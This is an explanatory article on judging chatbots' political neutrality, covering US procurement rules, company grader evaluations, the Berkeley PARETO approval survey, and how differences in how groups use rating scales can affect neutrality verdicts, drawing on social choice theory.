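# Can approval ratings from different political groups be compared on one scale?

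## How are approval ratings used to judge AI neutrality?

Political neutrality in AI concerns how chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should answer questions that divide the public, for instance whether abortion should be legal or whether the rich should pay more tax. Several groups have tried to measure it since 2025. The companies that make the chatbots have mostly used a second AI system to grade the answers. Some researchers instead show the same answer to supporters and opponents of a policy and ask each person how much they approve of the answer. They call the answer neutral when approval is equal on both sides and as high as it can be while remaining equal.

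### Why neutrality became something to measure

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which made neutrality a condition of federal purchasing in the United States. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) whose developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan tools, and that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them. This wording concerns developers' intent, which is different from the reactions that a survey of readers can measure.

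Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to make their language model contracts address both principles. The guidance lapses after two years unless the office decides otherwise. Vendors must provide basic documentation, and agencies may also ask for the results of a vendor's own bias evaluations and the method used, such as testing pairs of prompts on political topics. Neither Vought nor Trump set a score that models must reach or gave a definition that could be used to calculate one.

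Agencies have since applied the principles differently. The Department of Energy (2026) restated the two principles in a letter on acquisitions in May. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, removed most of the "unbiased AI principles" language from its new contract clause. The clause, in effect from October 19, now asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide factual answers, but the government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon has kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that gives acquisition leaders templates for writing the principles into solicitations and contracts. The memo's author, John Tenaglia, calls compliance mandatory.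 Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to show evidence of neutrality, and considerable freedom to choose that evidence.

### Automated graders and their limits

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own measurements of AI neutrality in autumn 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. One of the company's models, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 based on five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported bias scores about 30% lower for its GPT-5 models than for their predecessors.

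Anthropic published its method a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), when, according to Fortune (2025), the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair requesting the same kind of help from two opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than human raters, judged whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

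Automated graders are cheap and more consistent than people. When Anthropic repeated part of Claude's grading with GPT-5, the two models agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, against 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two graders working from the same instructions can agree and still both miss what a committed reader on one side would object to. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Anthropic's staff checked the disagreements by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one was polite but empty, or noticeably better argued than the other. Claude marked the same pairs down. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Somebody also has to decide what the grader should count as even-handed, and Anthropic conceded that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

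### Why some researchers ask people

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, California, proposed letting the public decide whether an AI system is neutral. He rejected defining neutrality as never changing anyone's mind, because the system would then have to hide good arguments. He also rejected defining it as stating only true facts, because the system could still mislead through the facts it left out or the way it framed the rest. He turned to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors aim for a text that all the major parties to a dispute can accept as an accurate account of their views, even if they disagree with each other. A survey can test whether a text meets that standard.

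Stray was not alone in giving up on neutrality as a property of the text itself. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) sets out eight techniques for doing so and calls for research into which of them users value. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had already asked users before Stray did, and found that people overwhelmingly perceive some popular models as left-leaning, as Harrison (2025) reported. Stray added a rule for picking the neutral answer from a set of candidates.

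### Maximum equal approval

Stray called his rule maximum equal approval, and in May 2026 he and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave it a mathematical form. Write $x$ for a question and $y$ for an answer to it. Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ stand for the approval that the answer receives from the two sides of the issue. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier, a term from economics, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. With $P(x)$ for the set of all such answers, the neutral answer $y^*$ is the member of that set with the smallest difference between the sides:

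$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in P(x)}\,|s_1(x,y)-s_2(x,y)|$$

The rule needs both parts. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 with each side, B scores 0.7 with each, and C scores 0.8 with one side and 0.6 with the other. A's scores are equal, but B scores higher with both sides, so A is off the frontier. B and C are both on the frontier, and B wins because its scores are equal. Without the frontier, a text that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral.

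In theory, both sides should approve of the winning answer equally. A writer can change a text in endless small ways that each move approval a little, so the Berkeley researchers expect the frontier to be a nearly unbroken line from the answers one side likes best to the answers the other side likes best. That line has to include an answer that both sides approve of equally. It can include only one, because if there were two, the higher-scoring one would beat the other on both sides. In practice, researchers can only pick the best of a handful of answers.

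One objection to the rule is that a comfortable falsehood might please everyone. The researchers reply that they apply the rule to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and that they expect each side to give lower ratings to misleading arguments from the other. They leave testing that expectation to future work. Stray had also warned that people with strong convictions tend to see even careful coverage as slanted against them (the hostile media effect), so the highest equal approval possible on the most bitterly disputed questions might be as low as 20%.

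### How the PARETO study worked

To test the rule, the Berkeley team ran a large survey of Americans and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. The survey covered 20 disputed issues in US politics, including abortion, gun control, deportation, school vouchers and the diversity programmes that Trump's order singles out. For each issue, the team wrote two opposing positions, with wording modelled on established opinion polls. The positions on gun control, for example, were support for stricter measures and support for protecting broad Second Amendment rights.

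They then collected ten questions per issue, 200 in all, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Of each ten, two were neutral, four leaned towards the policy and four leaned against it. Half of those eight leaned strongly. One of the milder questions was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Earlier tests had often used carefully neutral survey questions, which are unlike the way people usually talk to chatbots.

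Each question received eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five were default answers, written without an instruction to take a side, by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three. Two were single-side answers, one arguing for the policy and one against it, with the arguments stated as facts. It combined these two into a balanced answer with a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing that took no position. The supporters' paragraph came first for exactly half of the questions so that the order would not favour either side.

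The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The final sample had 7,434 people, after the team removed 51 for poor-quality or incomplete work and similar problems. The team aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. Conservatives were harder to find, so the team raised the payment for conservatives only, from $2.25 to $3.00, to fill their quota. The final sample was mostly female and fairly young, with an average age of 40.

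Each participant considered four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they stated their own position, read a question with one of its eight answers, and then rated how far they agreed with seven statements. Five statements were about the answer: it summarised the issue well, it was fair, it included the participant's view, it was biased against that view (scored in reverse), and "I approve of this AI response". The other two were that the participant could trust the AI system and that they would use it again. Responses to the seven statements correlated with one another, and the main results use the approval statement. The 7,434 participants each rated four answers on seven statements, giving 208,152 ratings.

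That is a large number, but only about 19 people read any single answer, counting both sides together (own calculation from the published totals). The team therefore pooled the ten questions on each issue, which gives about 186 readers for each kind of answer on each issue, or some 93 a side if the sides were equal in size. Small differences between groups of that size can decide which kind of answer ranks highest on a single issue. The averages over all 20 issues are much more reliable.

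In this design, a side is the group of people who hold one of the two positions on an issue, not a party or an ideology. The researchers labelled one position on each issue conservative and the other liberal so that they could add up results across issues. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty and favours school vouchers is on the liberal side of the first issue and the conservative side of the second.

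Participants chose among five categories, which the researchers turned into numbers: "strongly disagree" became 0, "disagree" 0.25, "neither agree nor disagree" 0.5, "agree" 0.75 and "strongly agree" 1. A group's average on this scale is its approval score for an answer. The approval gap is the conservative side's approval score minus the liberal side's, so a negative gap means liberals liked the answer better.

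### What the ratings showed

The table gives averages over all 20 issues. The last two columns show the share of issues on which an answer was on the Pareto frontier and the share on which it was the answer of maximum equal approval. Both columns compare only the eight answers the team tested. The researchers rounded each figure separately, so a gap can differ by 0.01 from the difference between the two scores beside it.

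| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Approval gap | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 85% | 0% |
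| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 85% | 60% |

The balanced answer did best by the researchers' rule. Its two scores were nearly equal, and it had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, while no default answer had it on more than three. This lead does not depend on subtracting one score from the other. The balanced answer also won 60% of the issues when the researchers used the ratio of the two scores, and again when they used only the lower score.

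Grok's default answer has the same average gap of −0.01, but it never came out as the neutral answer because other answers had higher approval from both sides. An average gap close to zero over 20 issues can also result from large gaps in opposite directions that cancel out, as Grok's did. Its answers had higher approval from the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and from the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy.

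On average, the other four defaults scored higher with the liberal side, GPT's by the widest margin, and the researchers concluded that these models lean liberal by default. But most of the defaults did better with the conservative side on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech.

People on each side gave their highest scores, about 0.75, to answers that argued their own case. Balanced answers scored lower, and the difference can be used to measure how much approval is lost by including the opposing view. The drop averaged less than 10% for each side but was much larger on some issues. Conservative approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberal approval fell by 14% on cutting police budgets. The researchers attributed these drops to disapproval of seeing the other side in the text at all. Some written comments fit that explanation. For example, one participant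 who read a balanced answer on school vouchers objected that the issue does not have two sides. However, giving both sides equal length does not guarantee equally good arguments, and the researchers acknowledged that people might find the case made for their own side weak.

How much agreement drops between single-side and balanced answers also depends on the statement people are asked about. Agreement that an answer is fair dropped by at most 2% on average. This matters for the definition of approval because Stray originally defined it more narrowly, as the percentage of each side who say that an answer fairly includes their view, whether or not it is the text they would have wanted. The 2026 study replaced that percentage with an average degree of agreement and put the broader statement of approval first. The general pattern held for the other statements too, with the balanced answer scoring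 above 0.60 on both sides.

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both, but high approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion and healthcare. Even the best answers fell slightly short of 0.75, the score a group would give if every member chose "agree". Charged questions lowered approval, whichever way they leaned.

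### The assumption behind the comparison

Each gap in the table is the difference between two groups' average ratings. GPT's default gap of −0.12 is about half the distance between two neighbouring categories, and the balanced answer's gap is a twenty-fifth of that distance. The Berkeley researchers recognised that balanced content might not get balanced approval, for instance if one side thinks less of AI in general. But the two sides could also differ in how readily they tick "agree", and the averages would not show whether a gap came from that or from a difference in what they think of the answer.

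Latent approval is the approval a person feels, which surveys can't measure directly. Scale use is how a person or group turns that feeling into one of the five categories. Reading equal scores as equal approval assumes that both sides use the scale the same way, so that "agree" reflects as much latent approval from an opponent of abortion as from a supporter of abortion rights.

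## How can equal approval produce unequal ratings?

Two groups can hold the same opinion and still choose different words for it. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, illustrated this with a survey that asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children, but not for their date of birth. Where life expectancy is low, "elderly" might start at 40, so a 45-year-old would choose it. In the United States the same person would probably choose "middle-aged". Comparing the two countries by these answers could easily make the younger population look older.

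Such reversals happen in real surveys. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who noted that people in Kerala live longer than those in any other Indian state but also report the most illness. People in Bihar, where medical care and education are poor, report far less. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala, although nobody would conclude that they are the least healthy of the three.

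### How a feeling becomes an answer

Researchers usually describe this problem with a threshold model, which represents each person's latent approval of an answer as a point on a line. Four thresholds divide the line into five sections, one for each rating category. People whose approval is below the lowest threshold choose "strongly disagree", people between the first and second thresholds choose "disagree", and so on up to "strongly agree" above the highest.

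Write $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$ for the thresholds, from lowest to highest. If latent approval in a group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of the group below threshold $k$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out that the most familiar version of this model, the ordered probit, uses the same thresholds for everybody. To represent differences in scale use, the model has to let thresholds vary between groups. If all four of a group's thresholds are higher by the same distance, the result is an offset, meaning that the group's ratings are lower by a roughly constant amount. Lower thresholds likewise give higher ratings. If the thresholds are further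 apart or closer together, the result is a stretch. Wider spacing puts more people in the middle categories, and narrower spacing puts more people at the ends.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups have the same distribution of latent approval for an AI answer, normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Group A's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Group B's are each 0.5 higher, at −1, 0, 1 and 2. A person whose latent approval is 0.7 would tick "agree" in group A and "neither agree nor disagree" in group B.

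Each threshold that a person's approval exceeds adds 0.25 to their rating, so a group's approval score is a quarter of the sum of the shares of its members above each of the four thresholds. For group A that is 0.25 × (0.977 + 0.841 + 0.500 + 0.159), or about 0.62. For group B it is 0.25 × (0.933 + 0.691 + 0.309 + 0.067), or 0.50. Half of group A agrees or strongly agrees with the approval statement, compared with 31% of group B.

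The gap of 0.12 is as large as GPT's, the largest that Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) found among default AI answers in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. If the shared mean is 0.95 instead of 0.5, the same two sets of thresholds give scores of 0.72 and 0.61, almost exactly GPT's scores with the liberal and conservative sides. A gap of this size could therefore arise without any difference in approval if one side's thresholds were half a standard deviation higher.

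An offset of this kind is also nearly constant. For any answer that group A scores between 0.38 and 0.75, group B's score is lower by 0.11 or 0.12. All the average scores in the PARETO study lie within that range, so it is reasonable to treat an offset there as one fixed number. A stretch raises some scores and lowers others, so adding a single number to every rating can't correct it. If a third group's thresholds were half as far apart as group A's, at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, its score for the same answer would be 0.67 instead of 0.62. But for an answer that both groups disliked, with a mean of −0.5, its score would be 0.33 instead of 0.38.

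### Habits of answering

One reason thresholds can differ between groups is response style, which Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, define as a tendency to answer in certain ways regardless of what a question is about. Some people agree readily (acquiescence) or disagree readily (disacquiescence). Others favour the two ends of the scale (extreme responding) or its middle (midpoint responding).

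The table shows these habits as thresholds (own calculation). The percentages are for the answer in the example, whose mean latent approval is 0.5. The last column gives the score for a disliked answer, whose mean is −0.5. Each habit moves the affected thresholds by 0.5, an illustrative amount rather than an estimate of the habit's actual strength.

| Habit | Thresholds | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree | Score, liked answer | Score, disliked answer |
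|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (group A) | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 2% | 14% | 34% | 34% | 16% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Slow to agree (group B) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Ready agreement | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Extreme answers | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 7% | 9% | 34% | 19% | 31% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Midpoint answers | −1.5, −1, 1, 1.5 | 2% | 4% | 62% | 15% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.41 |

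A tendency to agree with statements works as an offset, raising the scores of both the answers people like and the answers they dislike. Tendencies to choose the ends or the midpoint of the scale work as a stretch, changing how spread out the ratings are, and they affect the average much less. Extreme answering nearly doubles the share of people who strongly agree but adds only about 0.03 to the average score, because other people move from "disagree" to "strongly disagree".

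Midpoint answering hardly changes the average, but it lowers another common summary, the percentage who agree, from 50% to 31%. That percentage falls by the same amount in group B, so the two habits distort it equally, even though the offset distorts the average more.

These habits seem to be fairly lasting. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite research that found people's response styles were stable over a year, and their tendency to agree was stable over four years. Most studies in their review link less education to more agreement and more extreme answers, and several find more agreement among older people. People also give more extreme answers on topics that involve them more. If one side in a political survey cares more about an issue, its "strongly disagree" answers could therefore reflect either this tendency or stronger feelings about the text.

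People in the same country and culture can use rating scales differently. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) reports surveys of Qatari citizens, an unusually homogeneous population, about their economic well-being and their influence on government. Age, sex, education and social class were all related to how people used the scales. The two sides of an American political issue may well differ in some of these respects, but showing that liberals and conservatives use scales differently would require separate evidence.

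Response styles can also make a set of questions look more trustworthy than it is. In *Response styles in marketing research*, Baumgartner and Steenkamp found a correlation of 0.28 between consumers' health consciousness and their ethnocentrism, although the two had no obvious reason to be related. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, the correlation fell to 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles. Stray and colleagues treat the strong correlations among their seven statements as evidence that the statements measure a stable form of approval. Such approval probably explains part of the correlations, since the statements have similar content, but people who readily tick "agree" would also produce some correlation among the six favourable statements.

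### When the disagreement is real

Two sides may rate the same answer differently because they want different things from it, see different things in it, or use the rating scale differently. In the first two cases, one side really does approve less, and a rule based on approval should take that into account. In the third case, the gap in ratings is a measurement error.

The written comments in PARETO contain plenty of evidence that people want different things. One participant liked a Grok answer on gun control because it took a position immediately, and another liked an answer on taxing the wealthy because it favoured neither side. Some people found it dehumanising when answers weighed costs and benefits on moral questions. If one of these tastes were more common among conservatives than liberals, it would produce a gap in ratings that a correction for scale use should not remove. A gap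 caused by one side's greater distrust of AI should also remain, because that side's low ratings still accurately reflect its approval.

The best-known evidence that opponents see different things in the same text comes from television news. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of network coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair and impartial. The 68 students who described themselves as generally pro-Israeli gave an average rating of 2.9, and the 27 who described themselves as pro-Arab gave 6.7. Each group thought the same programmes favoured the other side, a pattern known as the hostile media effect.

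The two groups even disagreed about what the programmes contained. Pro-Arab students estimated that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students estimated 16%. Pro-Israeli students also expected 68% of neutral viewers to become more negative towards Israel, while pro-Arab students expected 37% to. Loose use of the word "biased" can't easily explain these differences, because the students were estimating percentages. Different perceptions of the content did not fully explain the disagreement about bias, which remained after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what each person had perceived. They attributed the rest to different standards, since viewers who believe that the truth is mostly on one side will think an even-handed report unfair to that side. This is a real disagreement about what a fair report should contain, although it resembles a difference in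 thresholds.

The hostile media effect doesn't always appear. The same researchers had earlier asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate specific newspaper and magazine articles after the 1980 election, and found no general tendency to perceive hostile bias. Few of those participants still felt strongly about either candidate. Perloff's review of some 30 years of later research describes hostile media effects in a variety of domains.

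*The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020) combined 46 results from 23 studies in which opposing groups rated the same material. On average, the groups' ratings of bias differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim also found a moderate effect, a correlation of about 0.30, but Krismer criticised its statistical methods and its failure to distinguish between quite different study designs. Krismer's analysis found no sign that journals had selectively published positive results. It also includes the "relative" version of the effect, in which both sides agree that a text leans one way but each judges it less favourable to itself than the other side does. That version is more relevant to default AI answers, which may in fact lean one way.

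A hostile media effect would not necessarily produce an approval gap. The Stanford students rated the direction of bias, so their averages moved apart. Participants in PARETO rated how much they approved, so if both sides saw a text as hostile, both approval scores would fall, and a gap would appear only if one side saw it as more hostile than the other did. PARETO's participants also didn't know which model had written an answer, so dislike of a particular company or its owner could not easily affect the ratings. A chatbot's origin may matter when people do know it. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) describes an experiment on hostile perceptions in China that compared corrections of climate misinformation from foreign and domestic AI.

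### Why one question cannot separate the explanations

Group B in the worked example had the same mean approval as group A, 0.5, and thresholds that were 0.5 higher. Suppose instead that group B has the same thresholds as group A but a mean of 0. The formula uses only the distance between each threshold and the mean, and the four distances are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in both versions. Both therefore give the same percentages in the five categories (7, 24, 38, 24 and 7). These percentages can't show whether group B likes the answer less than group A does, or likes it as much but is less ready to tick "agree". A larger sample would make the percentages more precise, but they would still fit both versions equally well.

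Kaplan and Zhao (2025) state in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* that, for any distribution, it is "impossible to distinguish" a change in the thresholds from a change in what people feel unless researchers restrict how the thresholds can differ. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

*A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) compares answers to a single question about happiness across countries. Indonesians gave higher answers than the average, and Padgett concluded that they might be happier or might simply tend to answer such questions higher. Differences in the spread of answers are ambiguous in the same way. The results from India could mean that the question separated happy from unhappy people less well there, or that Indians' answers were more varied for other reasons.

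Political scientists described this problem long before anyone rated chatbots. In 1977, John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey built a model for surveys in which voters place candidates on a scale. King and colleagues explain that the model allowed for each voter distorting the scale differently, and estimated the distortion using the candidates' true positions, which are the same for every voter. Henry Brady wrote in a 1985 article that people "understand the 'same' question in vastly different ways".

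Researchers need information from outside the question to separate the explanations, and for health they sometimes have it. Kaplan and Zhao discuss a 2004 study in which Maarten Lindeboom and Eddy van Doorslaer compared people's descriptions of their own health with a more objective index. Groups with different languages, incomes or education mostly used the categories in the same way, but older adults were somewhat more inclined to report good health than younger adults with similar limitations. There is no objective index of how much a person approves of a paragraph about abortion. The nearest substitute is to have everyone rate the same fixed examples, known as anchoring vignettes.

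Knowing which group has the lower thresholds is sometimes enough to interpret a gap in ratings. Kaplan and Zhao prove that if one group gives lower ratings than another even though none of its thresholds is higher, its latent level is lower over at least part of the distribution. For GPT's default answers, this means that if conservatives tick "agree" at least as readily as liberals, their lower ratings reflect lower approval. If conservatives tick "agree" less readily, the gap of 0.12 may exaggerate a real difference or come entirely from how the two groups use the scale.

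## Which neutrality verdicts need a common scale?

If conservatives and liberals use the rating scale differently, some conclusions about AI neutrality fail and others still hold. Economists learned to make this distinction while studying the similar problem of how to choose between policies when nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the methods available depend on which aspects of welfare people can compare.

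### Levels, units and zeros

The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* work as well for approval as for welfare. If levels are comparable, it makes sense to say that conservatives approve of an answer as much as liberals do. If units are comparable, it makes sense to say that switching from one answer to another raises conservative approval twice as much as it lowers liberal approval. A meaningful zero is a fixed point that is in the same place for both sides, such as the boundary between approval and disapproval.

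An offset distorts levels but not units, because adding the same amount to every conservative score doesn't change the distance between any two of them. A stretch distorts units and usually levels too. The table uses these definitions to classify conclusions that researchers might draw from PARETO. The classification and calculations are our own and use the averages over all 20 issues.

| Conclusion | Example | What must be comparable | Unaffected by an offset? |
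|---|---|---|---|
| An answer is on or off the Pareto frontier | Grok's default is off it, because Claude's scores higher with both sides | Nothing | Yes |
| One answer leans further towards a side than another | Claude's default leans further towards liberals than Grok's | Units | Yes |
| One answer has more total approval than another | 1.37 for the balanced answer, 1.32 for GPT's default | Units | Yes |
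| The sides approve equally, or one approves more | GPT's default has more approval from liberals | Levels | No |
| One answer's lower score beats another's (maximin) | 0.68 for the balanced answer, 0.60 for GPT's default | Levels | No |
| One answer has a smaller gap than another | 0.01 for the balanced answer, 0.12 for GPT's default | Levels and units | No |
| One answer's scores have a ratio closer to 1 | 0.99 for the balanced answer, 0.83 for GPT's default | Levels, units and zero | No |
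| Both sides' approval passes a fixed mark | Every issue had an answer above 0.60 with both sides | The mark itself | No |

To find the frontier, researchers only need to know how each side ranks the answers. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) studies choices between designs with competing goals, and notes that changing the scores for each goal does not change the frontier if the scores stay in the same order. Even if conservatives rated much more strictly than liberals, Grok's default would still rank below Claude's with both sides. This assumes that each side applies the same standard to every answer, and that its average ratings put the answers in the right order.

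Being on the frontier is a weak recommendation, though, since an answer that one side likes best is on it however much the other side dislikes it. Comparing how far two answers lean is more informative, and an offset can't affect the comparison, because any constant in the conservative scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Claude's default scored 0.04 higher than Grok's with conservatives and 0.09 higher with liberals, so it leans 0.05 further towards liberals. A stretch could reverse this result if 0.04 on the conservatives' scale stood for more approval than 0.09 on the liberals' scale. When conservatives prefer one answer and liberals prefer the other, a stretch can change how much further one leans towards liberals, but not which one does.

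Verdicts based on ratios need the most from a common scale, because they can change when the zero point moves. The researchers coded the five response categories from 0 to 1, with "strongly disagree" as 0, but they could have coded them from 1 to 5. Suppose one answer scores 0.55 with conservatives and 0.80 with liberals on the 0-to-1 coding, and another scores 0.60 and 0.40. The higher score is 1.45 times the lower for the first answer and 1.50 times for the second, so the first looks more equal. On the 1-to-5 coding, the ratios are 1.313 and 1.308, so the second looks more equal. Percentage losses also depend on the coding. Average conservative approval drops by 8% between the conservative answer and the balanced one on the 0-to-1 coding, and by 6% on the 1-to-5 coding.

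### How an offset changes the winner

Maximum equal approval, the rule that picks the frontier answer with the smallest gap between the groups' scores, requires both levels and units to be comparable across groups. For example, GPT's default, balanced and conservative answers have these average conservative and liberal scores in PARETO: P = (0.60, 0.72), Q = (0.68, 0.69) and R = (0.74, 0.48). Suppose conservatives use the scale more strictly, which lowers each of their scores by 0.08. Correcting for this means adding 0.08 back to each conservative score.

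| Answer | Measured scores | Measured gap | Corrected scores | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60, 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.68, 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Q | 0.68, 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.76, 0.69 | 0.07 |
| R | 0.74, 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.82, 0.48 | 0.34 |

All three answers stay on the frontier after the correction, but the most equal answer changes from Q to P. The balanced answer now favours conservatives by more than GPT's default favours liberals.

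To find where the choice flips, write $d$ for the amount added to the conservative scores. P and Q are equally unequal when

$$0.12-d=d-0.01$$

which gives $d=0.065$. Q wins below that offset and P wins above it. In the threshold model, conservatives would need thresholds a little over a quarter of a standard deviation higher than liberals' to produce such an offset (own calculation). If conservatives were instead the more generous raters, Q would keep its place until their scores were too high by 0.125, when R would overtake it.

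The balanced answer won just as often when Stray and colleagues used the ratio or maximin, but differences in scale use can still affect the result, because all three methods compare levels. With the ratio, the choice between P and Q flips at an offset of 0.066, almost the same point as before. With maximin, it flips at 0.09. At an offset of 0.08, the lower scores are 0.68 for P and 0.69 for Q, so Q still wins, but at 0.10 they are 0.70 and 0.69, so P wins.

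These break-even points are for averages over 20 issues. The Berkeley team chose a winner on each issue separately, so each issue has its own break-even point. That point could be much smaller where two answers have nearly equal gaps in opposite directions.

Researchers can use such figures without knowing the offset exactly. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes Sen's idea of partial comparability, under which one option ranks above another only if it does so on every comparison the evidence allows. Sen's example was that the Emperor Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, although nobody has an exact scale for such gains and losses. Similarly, evidence that the offset was between 0 and 0.05 would be enough to prefer Q to P.

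### Which rules are possible

Sen was responding to a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow assumed that each person's preferences are known only as a ranking, and looked for a method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking. The method had to work for any set of rankings, give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options using only people's preferences between those two. It couldn't always follow the same person's preferences. Arrow proved that no method meets all these conditions.

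Sen found that more detailed scores for each person don't avoid Arrow's result unless the scores are comparable between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that comparable scores offer the most promising way around it.

Which rules are possible depends on what can be compared between people. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) kept most of Arrow's conditions and required the method to treat everyone alike. They proved that if gains can be compared between people but levels cannot, the only remaining rule is utilitarianism, which picks the option with the highest total. Of the three answers, it picks Q whatever the offset, because a correction adds the same amount to all three totals. But an answer can have the highest total even if one side strongly disapproves of it, so this rule would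 be a poor test of neutrality.

D'Aspremont and Gevers assumed that levels can be compared between people but gains cannot, and derived leximin with the help of two further conditions. Leximin, like maximin, chooses the option whose worst-off person does best, but it breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. The first condition is that people who are indifferent between all the options should not affect the choice. The second only rules out the opposite principle, which would always favour the best-off.

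Stray and colleagues defend equal approval partly by appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, because on an unbroken frontier the answer with equal scores also has the highest minimum score. Researchers would also not need comparable units on such a frontier, since they would look for an exact match instead of comparing the sizes of gaps. Rachmilevitch describes the equal-score point, where the frontier meets the line of equal payoffs, as the "egalitarian solution" that Ehud Kalai introduced to bargaining theory in 1977. Every version still requires levels of approval that can be compared across groups.

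With only a few answers to choose from, picking the smallest gap on the frontier can give odd results that maximin avoids. Suppose B scores 0.55 with both sides, and C scores 0.50 with conservatives and 0.65 with liberals. B wins because its scores are equal. Now add A, which scores 0.80 with conservatives and 0.60 with liberals. A beats B with both sides, so B is no longer on the frontier. C then wins because its gap of 0.15 is smaller than A's gap of 0.20. Adding A has changed the winner from B to C, even though A doesn't win and C has the lowest minimum score of the three. Maximin would choose A.

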